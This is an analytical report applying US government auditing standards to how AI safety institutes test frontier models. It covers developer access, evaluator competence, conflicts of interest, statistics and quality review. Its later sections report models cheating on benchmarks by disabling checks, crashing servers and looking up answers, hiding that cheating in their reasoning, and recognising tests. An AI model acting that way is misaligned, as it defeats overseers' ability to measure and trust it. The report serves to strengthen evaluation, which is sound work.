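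The rules are harder for an AI office to follow. Most government auditors have a legal right to the records they need, so a refusal is unusual and embarrasses the body that refused. An AI office works at the developer's invitation. If it reports that a company withheld something, the company may withhold the next model as well. If it keeps quiet, readers would mistake a shallow test for a deep one, and the company would get a better result by giving less access. It would be safer to agree before testing starts that every report will list the access the office requested and the access it received. Company secrets need not prevent this, since GAO's rules let auditors leave out confidential information as long as they describe its general nature.

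### Five days and no version without safeguards

Suppose a developer gives an office access to a new model for five days but declines to supply a version without safeguards. The office asks the model 200 questions to find out whether it could help someone make a chemical weapon. The model answers 20 correctly, gets 30 wrong and refuses the other 150.

If refusals count as failures, the model scored 10%. If it knew the answer to every question it refused, its true score would be 85%, since (20 + 150) / 200 = 0.85. The test cannot distinguish between these cases. The true score could even be above 85%, because better prompts might have turned some of the 30 wrong answers into right ones, and the office had no time to try.

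The office may publish this:

> "In five working days, with the developer's safeguards on, the model correctly answered 20 of our 200 questions and refused 150. The developer did not give us a version without safeguards, so we could not determine what the model can do."

It may not publish this:

> "The model does not give meaningful help to people who want to make chemical weapons."

A sentence such as "We found no evidence that the model helps people to make chemical weapons" is the harder case. It might be literally true, but most readers would take it to mean that the office had looked properly. GAO requires auditors to disclose facts whose omission would mislead readers, so the office would need to mention the missing version and the five days right beside that sentence.

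The office also cannot call the safeguards strong, because the evaluators thought of the 150 blocked requests in a week, and a determined attacker would have longer. But if one of the 20 correct answers had been a workable recipe for a nerve agent, the office could report that the model supplied it, and the missing access would not weaken that finding.

All four of GAO's options are useful here. Under the first, the office could ask whether another government's institute had tested a version without safeguards. Under the second, it could narrow its question to what the product, as configured that week, gave people who asked. That question is worth answering, but the answer would become much less reassuring if someone found a way around the safeguards after release. The publishable text above uses the third option. Under the fourth, if the office had established that the developer released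 the model without letting anyone outside the company test its full abilities, it could report that as a separate finding.

### What recent proposals would change

AEF-1, a 2025 standard by Stosz and colleagues, sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need at least open-ended access to query the model and preferably access to its internals. They also need enough computing power for exploratory tests, enough time, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. Staff at METR, which is itself an evaluator, contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). The office in the example would probably have too little time to meet the standard, and arguably too little technical access.

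AEF-1 is useful for judging completed evaluations, but Adan and colleagues object that it presupposes an evaluator with enough access to be judged. They would also ask whether the evaluator can choose its own targets, publish without permission, and test a company's next model after an unwelcome report on the current one. A government office could get a good AEF-1 result for every test it runs and still be unable to do any of these things.

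Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to label how much confidence an audit justifies. The first is the best of current practice. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. Such labels would have helped readers of the 40 American evaluations, and an office could adopt them without a new law.

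Charnock and colleagues use a similar scale of three access levels and match the level to the decision at stake. Black-box access with little information might be enough for a minor update. If the decision to release a model depends on the result, they suggest white-box access and comprehensive information.

The most detailed proposal for resolving disputes comes from Kalkar and colleagues, who write about independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that governments would license to assess AI. It would work roughly as follows:

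1. Before testing, the evaluator writes a plan that sets out the question, the version of the system and the access it needs.
2. An oversight body checks that the requests are proportionate to the question and the risk.
3. If the company objects to a request, it proposes an alternative.
4. If they cannot agree, a neutral arbitration authority makes a binding decision.
5. The report separates what passed, what failed and what the evaluator could not assess because information was missing.

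Kalkar and colleagues want a well-supported finding of "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid result, so that companies can't improve their assessments by withholding information. In the example, the office would publish "insufficient evidence" for chemical weapons instead of a score of 10%.

A developer that suspects its model is dangerous would much prefer a verdict of "insufficient evidence" to one of "dangerous", so it gains by withholding access if customers and officials treat the first verdict as neutral. It loses only if they treat that verdict as a bad sign, or if the law delays release until someone supplies the evidence. Companies with safe models would then have a reason to grant access, to avoid being grouped with those that withhold it. CAISI and UK AISI could immediately start writing plans and reporting what they could not assess. Binding arbitration would need a statute,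 as would access duties like those in the FRONTIER Act.

### The developers' case for limits

Developers have good reasons to limit what they give some evaluators. A model without safeguards could help a malicious evaluator, or anyone who stole it from an evaluator, commit a cyberattack. Researchers have shown that the probabilities a model returns can reveal details of its design. Someone who tests models for several companies may accidentally pass trade secrets between them. Documents about filters can show attackers how to get past them. UK AISI's report on its own cyber evaluation shows that even a capable government tester can lose control of a test.

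Access also takes time. Engineers have to set it up and supervise it, and a month of testing can delay a release while competitors go ahead. The developer may change the model during that month, so the evaluators may report on a version that nobody will use. The industry is therefore cautious. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, supports rigorous, secure and "fit-for-purpose" outside assessments "where appropriate". This leaves open who decides when an assessment is appropriate, and under a voluntary agreement the developer decides.

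Most of the security concerns are about how evaluators get access, and there are known precautions for this. Charnock and colleagues list accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything an evaluator does, staff screening, and rooms at the company where evaluators can read documents but not remove them. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets under controlled terms with financial auditors, product-testing laboratories and potential buyers. A law that required companies to give access could also require these precautions. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the oversight body check evaluators' physical and computer security and revoke the designation of any that mishandle a company's information. Security is an even weaker reason to refuse access to a government office with cleared staff and classified facilities, which the American agreements already provide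 for.

Evaluators may also need to keep their test questions secret, but when an office tests a model through the developer's interface, the developer can usually read them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot meant to protect both sides. AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works, tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google could not see, and Google kept its own assets hidden from AVERI. Special hardware verified which software was running. The pilot weakens the claim that deep testing must expose one side's secrets. But both sides still had to trust parts of a system that included Google, so the method reduces AVERI's dependence on the company without ending it.

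The argument about release dates is harder to answer, because delay has real drawbacks that no security measure removes. Developers could reduce them by sharing early versions of the model from training. Evaluators could then build and debug their tests before the final model was ready, and spend the last days before release rerunning them on the version the public would get.

Compelled access would not guarantee cooperation. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which relied on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, to retrieve data from its automated system. When the state's Auditor General asked for data, the agency failed to provide it in a credible, complete and timely form, which hurt the audits. A legal right to an AI developer's records could fail in the same way if only the developer's engineers knew how to extract them, so a law on access would probably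 have to set deadlines and require the developer to provide staff who can help.

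## Competence, and the problem of hiring from the companies

An office with full access to a model still needs people who know how to evaluate it. Without them, the office may report in good faith that a dangerous model is harmless.

### What GAGAS requires of a team

GAO's *Competence* sets an unconditional staffing requirement. Before the work begins, management "must" assign a team that collectively has the competence to do it, and each member must be competent for their own role. No single person has to know everything, but an office could not agree to a biology test and look for a biologist afterward.

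The required level of skill rises with the role. Auditors who only carry out procedures need basic proficiency, because their work involves little ambiguity. Supervisors need intermediate proficiency, and the directors who review and sign reports need advanced proficiency because they deal with the most uncertain questions. GAO also warns that years of auditing experience may be a poor measure of competence, since two people can learn very different things in the same time.

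A team that needs help from another field can use a specialist, such as a virologist, but should first determine that the specialist is qualified and competent. It can look at the specialist's licences, reputation, earlier work and knowledge of the field's technical standards, and may have to reassess the specialist if the results look odd. GAO also considers bias, conflicts of interest and the influence of others, because they can distort an expert's judgment.

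AI testing has no established licence, so an office has to judge candidates mostly by their reputation and earlier work. Many of the best candidates did much of that work inside AI companies, where outsiders can't see it.

### Eighty hours every two years

Under GAO's *Continuing Professional Education*, auditors should complete at least 80 hours of training every two years, with at least 20 in each year. At least 24 of the 80 hours must concern government, government auditing or the environment in which the audited body operates. The other 56 can cover anything that directly improves the auditor's professional expertise. Fifty minutes count as an hour, so the total is about 67 actual hours, or slightly more than four working days a year.

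The exemptions are fairly narrow:

- Auditors who only carry out procedures, and spend less than 20% of their time on GAGAS work, may skip the 56 hours but not the 24.
- Nonsupervisory auditors who spend less than 40 hours a year on GAGAS work may skip all the training, as may students on temporary placements.
- Illness, parental leave or military service can reduce the requirement, but a heavy workload or a tight budget can't.
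- Outside specialists are exempt. Specialists on the office's own staff who work as members of the team must comply, although training in their own field counts towards the 24 hours.

Auditors who fall short may get two extra months to catch up. After that, they cannot work on GAGAS engagements until they have caught up.

On-the-job training doesn't count, which makes the rule a poor fit for AI testing. An evaluator who spent three months learning to break a new kind of safeguard would earn no hours for it, but could earn up to 20 by writing an article about it.

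### What a team testing a frontier model needs to know

The first skill is elicitation. IFP points out that a model's performance increasingly depends on its "scaffolding", the software and tools around it, so evaluators have to experiment to find the best set-up. They also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to check whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty.

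The team also needs statistical expertise. In the 32-step network attack described earlier, Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two of ten. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45% for Kimi K3 and from about 2.5% to 56% for GPT-5.5. These results alone therefore don't establish which model is the better attacker, even though GPT-5.5 succeeded twice as often.

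Someone on the team must also know what a real attacker or weapon-maker would need. IFP expects the US center to develop its chemical, biological and nuclear tests with agencies that already have this expertise, such as the Energy Department. The team also needs someone to protect secrets and keep AI agents contained.

Hours of training are a poor guide to any of these skills. There is some evidence that formal requirements are also a poor guide to the quality of ordinary accountants. John Barrios, an accounting scholar, studied American states as they began to require 150 hours of college credit for an accounting licence. Fewer people entered the profession, and those who qualified under the rule were no better than their colleagues on several measures. But he studied entry requirements, so his findings don't show whether continuing education improves audits.

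An AI office could measure competence more directly by giving its evaluators a model with a known hidden ability and seeing whether they find it. The 24-hour part of the GAO rule still seems worth copying, because machine-learning researchers usually keep up with their own field without being told to, but few have studied evidence rules, conflicts of interest or what readers are entitled to expect from a public report.

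### How the two offices recruit

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its 2026 job advertisement, *Misuse Red Team*, gives salaries from £65,000 to £145,000, which include a "technical allowance" on top of ordinary civil service pay. At the top level, the allowance makes up almost half the pay (£70,395, on a base salary of £74,605). The institute asks for hands-on research with language models and a record of peer-reviewed publications, and candidates go through a technical assessment and a research interview. It also offers five days off for learning, which would slightly exceed GAO's annual average if staff spent them on qualifying courses.

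In December 2025 the US center advertised for a research scientist, paying $120,579 to $195,200. The duties listed in NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* included designing sound evaluations and checking the tests for flaws. The top salaries at the two offices are roughly similar, so pay alone doesn't explain why the British institute has more than three times the staff.

The American post was also open only to US citizens, while UK AISI may be able to hire people of any nationality. The American rule is understandable in an office that does classified work, but it excludes many researchers at American AI companies.

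Neither office can match the companies' pay. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of the federal pay scales at around $250,000, which it calls "a fraction" of what companies offer even the median AI specialist. The institute is an advocacy group, but IFP also concludes that the center would have to pay senior researchers more than the normal federal maximum.

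People who accept less money for public service may still want a job that will last. In March 2025 the Commerce Department dismissed 73 probationary employees at NIST, according to Route Fifty's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees, including CHIPS staff* (2025). Forty-two of them had joined under a law meant partly to bring in experts on critical technologies. Probationary staff are mostly recent hires, so NIST's newest recruits were the easiest to dismiss. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. If the officials stop supervising tests, the center will lose some of the advanced proficiency that GAO expects of directors.

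### The cap on technical experts

A 2022 law lets NIST appoint up to 15 experts without following the usual hiring rules and pay them above the usual limits, up to the Vice President's salary (U.S. Code, *Hiring critical technical experts*, 2024). All of NIST shares these 15 posts, and the power expires in August 2027.

The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a bill that would give the US center its own statute, includes a similar power for the center alone.

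| | Number of experts | Pay ceiling | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, existing law | 15 for the whole institute | Vice President's salary | Until August 2027 |
| US center, under the bill | 15 for the center | Vice President's salary | Five years from enactment |
| Energy Department, existing law | 60 | Level II of the senior officials' scale, which is lower | Permits appointments for specific project or research needs |

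The Energy Department's figures come from the U.S. Code's *Special hiring authority for scientific, engineering, and project management personnel*.

When the committee considered the bill on 25 June 2026, its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to remove the cap of 15 but withdrew it, acknowledging that nobody yet knew the right number, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He did the same with an amendment to raise the center's authorised funding from $20 million a year to $100 million. The committee approved the bill unanimously with both limits in place.

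At $20 million a year, money would probably limit the center before the cap did. IFP estimates that an employee on $195,200 costs about $350,000 with overheads, so 15 such employees would cost $5.25 million, more than a quarter of the budget. Experts at the higher ceiling would cost more. With $100 million, the cap would matter much more. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a broader House draft, the Great American AI Act, would provide $300 million over three years and let the center pay experts above the usual limits.

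The bill would require a yearly report to Congress on gaps in the center's staff, with advice on filling them through, for example, fellowships or temporary assignments from "non-governmental entities", which could include AI companies. The bill has no conflict-of-interest rules for people who join this way, so the center would depend on general federal law.

### Where the experts come from

Both offices already rely on former company staff. Transformer reported in July that the US center's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI. It also reported that many people considered the center's technical staff among the strongest in Washington. At UK AISI, the chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and the chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The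 institute tells applicants that they will work with former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind.

Government evaluation bodies have good reason to hire from the companies, which have the most advanced models, the most computing power and the most practice at getting a model to do difficult things. Someone who has trained a frontier model knows where its safeguards tend to be weak and which explanations from a developer sound implausible.

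Experience at the companies also creates the self-interest and familiarity threats described earlier, because recruits may own shares, have friends there or hope to return. An office that refused to hire anyone with such ties would look more independent, but without their expertise it might miss the dangerous capability it was looking for.

### The American and British rules

American law has separate rules for financial interests and for ties to former employers. Section 208 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime for executive branch employees to take part personally and substantially in a particular matter that would have a "direct and predictable effect" on their own or a spouse's financial interests. An employee with such an interest can sell it, stay out of the matter (recusal) or, in some cases, get a written waiver. Regulations exempt small holdings of publicly traded shares,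 but that exemption doesn't cover shares in an unlisted AI company, however small the holding.

A separate ethics regulation covers work on matters involving former employers. For a year after leaving a company, employees should normally stay out of matters in which the company is a party if a reasonable person who knew the facts would question their impartiality. The period is two years if the company made them an exceptional payment after learning about the government job. During the one-year period, an agency official can still decide, case by case, to let an employee take part if the government's need for that person's expertise outweighs the concern about their impartiality.

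British rules leave more to the department's discretion. The Civil Service Management Code requires civil servants to declare any shares whose value they could increase through their official position, and to follow instructions about keeping, selling or managing them. Outsiders in senior roles may negotiate individual terms. UK AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, is a partner in a technology investment firm, and the government has published a list of his interests. He and the department's top civil servant agreed measures to manage the conflicts.

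Both countries also restrict people who leave. Former US officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter in which they took part personally and substantially, and senior ones also may not lobby their old agency for a period after leaving. But they can usually take a job at the company straight away. Britain's Business Appointment Rules can make senior officials wait before taking a job, or impose other conditions on them, for up to two years.

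### Shares in a rival company

Suppose an evaluator leaves Company A in January with unlisted shares worth $400,000. In May the office wants the evaluator to test a new model from Company B, a close competitor.

The evaluator's financial stake in Company A could make them too harsh on Company B or too lenient. If a damaging report on Company B raised Company A's value by 2%, the evaluator would gain $8,000. But such a report might also lead the government to restrict all frontier models, including Company A's. Company A's next model might have the same weakness, so a strict standard in May could hurt Company A in September. An evaluator who is anxious not to seem to be sabotaging a competitor might also resolve every doubt in Company B's favor.

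Readers who learned about the shares would know that the report might be unreliable, but not whether to treat the model as safer or more dangerous than reported.

The American rule on former employers would probably not keep this person out, because Company A isn't a party to the test of Company B's model. Employees are, however, supposed to raise other circumstances that might cast doubt on their impartiality. Whether Section 208 applies depends on how direct and predictable the financial effect would be. If Company B's release depended on the result, the effect on a close rival might well meet that standard. The effect of a routine test might be too speculative. The law could therefore let the evaluator work on the test even though a reasonable outsider might object. In Britain, the evaluator would declare the shares and the department would decide.

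Under GAGAS, the office would need to address the threat in either case. The simplest solution is for the evaluator to sell the shares before joining. Federal employees required to sell can often defer the capital gains tax by reinvesting in approved funds. But a private company may restrict sales of its shares, in which case the office has to rely on recusal.

### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves | Cost in competence |
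|---|---|---|---|
| Selling shares | The financial stake | Friendships, loyalties, hopes of returning | Small, unless candidates refuse the job |
| Recusal | A direct role in the affected tests | Influence on other tests | The loss of people who may know the model best |
| Waiting period before joining | Some familiarity with the company | Shares and settled opinions | High, because knowledge goes out of date |
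| Waiting period after leaving | Some of the incentive to please a future employer | Hope of a job once the period ends | Harder recruitment |
| Mixed team | One person's control of the result | Blind spots that the whole team shares | Small for each test, but the office needs more staff |
| In-house training | Reliance on company experience | Staff who later leave for the companies | Several years of delay |

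The more widely the office applies recusal, the fewer evaluators it has for each test. A team of twelve might have four people from Company A, three from Company B, three from Company C and two from universities. If people stay out only of tests of their former employer's models, the office still has eight evaluators for Company A's model and nine for each of the others. If they must also stay out of tests of its competitors' models, only the two academics can test anything. Recusal is a poor remedy for shares, because a shareholder would have to stay out of tests of competitors' models too, and the leading AI companies all compete with one another. Selling the shares is much better. Recusal suits former employers, because it affects one company and can end after a set time.

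Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for private auditors both when they come from AI companies and when they leave for them. A wait before joining works partly by letting a person's knowledge go out of date. British officials relied on this effect when they advised the former prime minister Rishi Sunak about a job at Anthropic. The *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* noted that 14 months without access to government information had reduced the information's "likely currency", although it was hard to show that all of it was obsolete. But a researcher who spent 14 months away from frontier models would lose much of the knowledge that made the hire worthwhile. A wait before returning to industry doesn't have this drawback while the person works for the office, but it means that people who have already accepted lower pay must wait longer to return to higher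 pay.

A mixed team can keep more of the expertise. Based on GAO's division of roles, a former company researcher could run tests while someone without ties to the industry sets the scope and approves the conclusions. This would suit a weak tie, such as a job at the company three years earlier. It wouldn't resolve a conflict under section 208, because even advising on a matter can count as taking part. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that auditors who lack a particular skill use subcontractors or form consortia.

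Training people from universities and government laboratories would reduce dependence on the companies over time. UK AISI already accepts junior researchers. IFP mentions borrowing staff temporarily from other federal agencies, and from universities and nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. But beginners need experienced colleagues to teach them, and for now many of those will have come from the companies. Trained staff may also leave for better-paid jobs at the companies, in which case the public will have paid to train the industry's employees.

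For most hires, it seems best to have them sell their shares on arrival, recuse themselves from their former employer's models for a year, and work in a mixed team afterwards. Some good people would be unavailable for some tests, but the office would rarely have nobody able to do a test.

### Conflict and association

All these remedies assume that an office can identify what might distort a person's judgment. A conflict of interest involves a particular task, and it usually weakens or ends when the person sells the shares, stays out of the test or has been away from the company for long enough. Barring someone for an association is different, because the objection is to the company or group people associate them with, whatever work they would do.

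If the objection to a hire is a conflict of interest, it should disappear once the person sells all their holdings and stays out of every test of the old employer's models. Officials should also apply it equally to people from other companies. On both counts, the removal of Collin Burns in April looks more like a bar for association. The Commerce Department's public explanation mentioned neither a conflict nor recusal, and three months later a former OpenAI researcher was still running the center's safety work. Officials never fully explained the decision, so they may have had undisclosed reasons.

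Such a bar can harm the office well beyond the loss of one person. Other researchers from the same company may decide not to apply, and those already on the staff learn that their jobs may depend on the government's relations with their old employer. A researcher with no conflict of interest could then lose the job for having worked at a disfavoured company, while one from a favoured company keeps it despite a real conflict.

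Team members who learned to test models at the same company may share its methods and assumptions, and therefore miss the same flaws, even if none of them owns shares in it or wants to go back. An office can address this by hiring from several companies and from outside the industry, so that no single company's former staff dominate a test.

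## Evidence, supervision and quality management

Experienced evaluators with no conflicts of interest can still publish a conclusion that their tests do not support. GAGAS therefore also has rules for the work itself, covering evidence, supervision, records and the office's checks on its own methods.

### Enough evidence, of the right kind

Auditors must have "sufficient, appropriate evidence" for their findings, however short the deadline. GAO uses "sufficient" to mean enough evidence to persuade a knowledgeable person that the findings are reasonable. Auditors need more evidence when the risk of a wrong conclusion is higher. "Appropriate" refers to the quality of the evidence, which must be relevant (logically connected to the question), valid (representing what it is meant to represent) and reliable (giving consistent results when measurements are repeated).

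Collecting more evidence does not help if it is the wrong kind. For example, even 10,000 reliable written answers to chemistry questions would not be valid evidence of what a novice could achieve in a laboratory.

An audit finding has up to four elements: the criteria (what should be the case), the condition (what is the case), the cause of any difference, and its effect. Auditors need only the elements their question requires. An office that wants to know how often a model solves hacking tasks can report the condition alone. If it wants to call the model too dangerous to release, it also needs a criterion for "too dangerous" and evidence about the effect on real victims.

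The US center has begun to write more specific guidance for AI. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers tests in which software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the results. Its three groups of practices cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. The July guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on NIST AI 800-2 and still links to the draft version, so the American guidance is best treated as provisional.

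The network asks evaluators to define the ability they want to measure before they choose a test, and then to justify the test as a measure of it. It also warns that automatic scoring leads evaluators to test whatever a machine can score easily. In chemistry, that could mean testing recall of facts when the concern is whether the system can give practical help.

### Fifteen tasks out of fifty

Suppose an office gives a model one attempt at each of 50 hacking tasks, and the model solves 15. The office has agreed to warn ministers unless it can show that the model would solve fewer than 40% of all tasks of this kind.

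The observed rate is 15/50, or 30%. The office can use a Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions in small samples, to estimate how far chance might have moved the result. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of tasks and *z* is 1.96 (the value for 95% confidence), the two ends of the interval are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

This gives a midpoint of 31.4% and a margin of 12.3 points, so the interval runs from about 19% to 44%. Because 40% lies inside the interval, the test cannot show whether the true rate is above or below 40%. The office should report the 30% with its interval and tell ministers that the question remains open.

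With 13 successes, the upper end of the interval would have been 39.6%, just low enough. A larger test would also have helped, since 30 successes in 100 tasks give an interval of about 22% to 39.6%.

Repeating the same tasks is a poor substitute for adding new ones. If the office ran each of 50 tasks ten times, and the model always solved the same 15 and always failed the other 35, the model would succeed in 150 of the 500 runs. An analyst who treated the runs as independent would calculate an interval from 26% to 34%. That interval would be too narrow, because the office would have learned nothing from the extra 450 runs about how the model does on other tasks.

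NIST addresses this problem in a separate report on statistics, NIST AI 800-3. The report distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its "generalized accuracy" on the wider range of questions they represent. Future Ethics, a blog that summarises the report, notes that evaluators often calculate confidence intervals with methods that don't match the quantity they are estimating. NIST recommends generalized linear mixed models, which separate differences between questions from variation in a model's answers to the same question. NIST tested this method on results from 22 AI models and three benchmarks, and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

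Even a correctly calculated interval accounts only for chance variation in which tasks the office used. It also assumes the 50 tasks are a random sample, although nobody has a complete list of hacking tasks to draw from. If the evaluators wrote poor prompts or chose tasks unlike real attacks, the true rate could lie well outside the interval.

### Models that cheat

Some of the 15 successes may not be real. In December 2025, Hamin and Edelman published the results of a search through the US center's old test transcripts, using an AI tool the center had built for the purpose. They defined cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement.

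| Benchmark | What models did | Runs that succeeded by cheating (minimum) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up later versions of the code they had to repair | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in order to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw | 4.8% |

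Even rates this low can change the result in the example, because 4.8% of 50 runs is 2.4 runs and a difference of two successes can be enough. Suppose two of the model's 15 successes came from crashing the server. If the office counts those runs as failures, the model has 13 successes in 50 tasks, and the office can report a rate below 40%. If it excludes them, the model has 13 successes in 48 tasks, the upper end of the interval rises to 41%, and the office can no longer report a rate below 40%.

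Either choice is defensible, because crashing the server does not show whether a model can exploit the flaw. The best solution is to close the loophole and run the two tasks again, if the office still has access to the model. Otherwise it should follow a rule that it wrote down before the test, because an evaluator who knows the results could choose whichever rule gives the more welcome answer, perhaps without noticing.

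Cheating also distorts comparisons between models. NIST points out that it effectively penalises models that keep to the spirit of the instructions. It cites Scale AI, which found that performance fell by about 15% after blocking models' access to a website that hosted many of the benchmarks. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common tests, so that any success had to come from cheating, and found that some leading models cheated in most cases.

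The British institute, AISI, has found the same problem in its own tests. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reported that every model in its analysis sometimes tried to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, there were five models, and GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of cases. This figure isn't comparable with the American ones because AISI counted attempts that broke a task's rules or went outside its scope, while the US center counted only successes.

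Asking a model about its behaviour is not a reliable way to check for cheating. When UK AISI did this, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Models often wrote nothing about the cheating in their reasoning, and some considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. In audit terms, a transcript of a model's actions is closer to direct observation, which makes it more reliable evidence than the model's own account.

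The institute's staff read transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations. As far as they know, no cheating went unnoticed in the results they report. They also use an automated monitor, and estimated how much cheating it misses by testing it on cases people had already found. That estimate can't cover cheating too subtle for either people or the monitor to detect, the kind more capable models seem most likely to attempt.

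### Models that recognise a test

A model that identifies a likely test may behave better than it would for an ordinary user, or deliberately perform badly. Apollo Research had a similar concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5. Statistical methods do little to correct this, because recognizing the test can bias every run in the same direction. An office could expand its test from 50 tasks to 5,000 and get a very narrow confidence interval around the wrong rate.

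When a model detects that it is being tested, this undermines an ability test only if the model then performs below its ability. A working exploit proves the ability whether or not the model detected the test. Detection does much more damage to tests of what a model tends to do, such as whether it will deceive its user, because the model may behave well only when it detects a test.

Bad behaviour in a test can also be ambiguous, because the model may assume that nobody will get hurt. In July 2026, agents being tested at UK AISI acted against outsiders. In its technical paper, the institute called it "uncertain to what extent the model recognised" that its targets were real (quoted in Willison, 2026).

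More realistic tests should help, and the International Network asks evaluators to imitate real use as far as is practical. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes growing calls for tests that are both more realistic and harder to manipulate or memorise. Those two goals will sometimes conflict. A realistic hacking test, for example, may need a live internet connection, which lets the model look up answers and also attack outsiders.

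To follow the GAGAS rule on limitations, an AI office would disclose beside the affected findings:

- how staff looked for each problem, and in how many runs;
- how many runs involved cheating, how the office scored them, and whether another reasonable scoring rule would change the conclusion;
- whether staff could read the model's reasoning;
- how often the model showed signs of suspecting a test, and whether it behaved differently in those runs;
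- what these checks would probably have missed.

### A record that a stranger could follow

GAO's *Audit Documentation* sets a useful test for records. An experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit should be able to understand from the file what the team did, what evidence it obtained and how it reached its conclusions. The auditor needs to know the subject as well as auditing, so the equivalent reader for an AI evaluation is a capable evaluator from another office.

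That evaluator would need to know the exact model version, the prompts, the tools the model could use, the active safeguards, the number of attempts and the limit on computing power for each attempt. The file should also identify the version of the scoring software, since a change in that software can look like a change in the model.

GAGAS's record-keeping rules are too lax for AI testing. Auditors must identify the documents they examined but need not keep copies, because a reviewer can usually go back to the original documents. An evaluator often can't go back to an unreleased model, because the developer may have altered or withdrawn it. The transcripts may be the only lasting evidence, so the office should save all of them in full, under strict security if they contain working attacks.

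GAGAS also lets auditors change their objectives during an audit if they record the change and the reason. AI evaluators need some of this freedom for elicitation. Under the network's guide, they should document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A stricter approach would be to develop the prompts on one set of tasks, then freeze the prompts and scoring rules and run the final test on unused tasks. The office could still explore afterwards if it labelled those results exploratory.

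### Supervisors and second opinions

Supervisors should follow the work as it happens and adjust the plan when something unexpected turns up. Someone must review the evidence before the report comes out. Graduate School USA's *Guiding Audit Supervisors in Understanding Key GAGAS Standards* notes that an experienced team on a routine job may need less oversight than a new team on a risky one. Few tests of a frontier model are routine, so even an experienced team may need close oversight.

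Scoring should be checked too. The International Network wants evaluators who use automatic scoring to compare it with human judgments on a representative sample. Checking a sample saves time when a test has thousands of answers, but it could miss important mistakes in the example. If the automatic scorer made two mistakes in 50 runs, a person who re-scored 20 randomly chosen runs would have a 36% chance of missing both, and two mistakes are enough to change the conclusion. When a test is small and the result is close to a threshold, a person should re-score all of it.

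GAO also provides for an engagement quality review, in which a competent person from outside the team examines the team's most important judgments. The reviewer discusses those judgments with the team's director, reads the supporting records and considers whether the conclusions are appropriate. The director may not release the report until the reviewer confirms that the review is complete. If the reviewer's concerns remain unresolved, the reviewer must tell others in the organisation that the review cannot be completed.

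This review is optional, but GAO requires each office to decide whether it needs one. GAO suggests it for audits that are highly technical or contentious, as most tests of dangerous capabilities are. Some offices use a narrower check called referencing, in which an experienced auditor verifies the report's facts and figures and confirms that the conclusions follow from the evidence. A referencer would notice if the report gave the upper end of the interval as 34% instead of 44%. A quality reviewer should also ask why the office chose 40% as its threshold.

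GAO expects reviewers to work at suitable points throughout the audit, not only on the draft report. This would suit an AI office that loses access to the model after 20 days, because a faulty prompt that a reviewer finds on day three can still be fixed. But a reviewer who helps design the test becomes partly responsible for it, so the office needs a rule limiting how much advice reviewers give. In a small office, the only other person who understands the test may already be on the team, so the reviewer may have to come from another country's institute.

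### The developer's reply, and corrections

Auditors normally show their findings to the audited body and include its views in the report. If the body raises a valid objection, the auditors change the report. If they disagree with an objection, they explain why. They can publish without the body's comments if it refuses to reply or takes too long.

An AI developer might notice that the office used the wrong settings and so underestimated the model. It might also try to negotiate a milder conclusion. If the office prints the developer's comments and its own answer alongside the findings, readers can judge both. The office can share its findings and enough examples to explain them without handing over all the test questions.

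Under GAGAS, auditors publicly withdraw a report if they discover after publication that they lacked sufficient, appropriate evidence or had a serious conflict of interest. An AI office might have to do the same if a better monitor found cheating in old transcripts, which is another reason to keep the transcripts. If the office quietly replaced the number on its web page, ministers and companies would go on relying on the old one.

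### Quality management, step by step

Checking reports one at a time does not reveal whether the same mistake keeps happening, so the 2024 edition of GAGAS requires a system of quality management for the whole office. The AI details below are hypothetical.

1. **Set objectives.** GAO lists them under six headings, including leadership, resources and the performance of the work. One is that an office takes on an audit only if it has the time and resources to do it properly.
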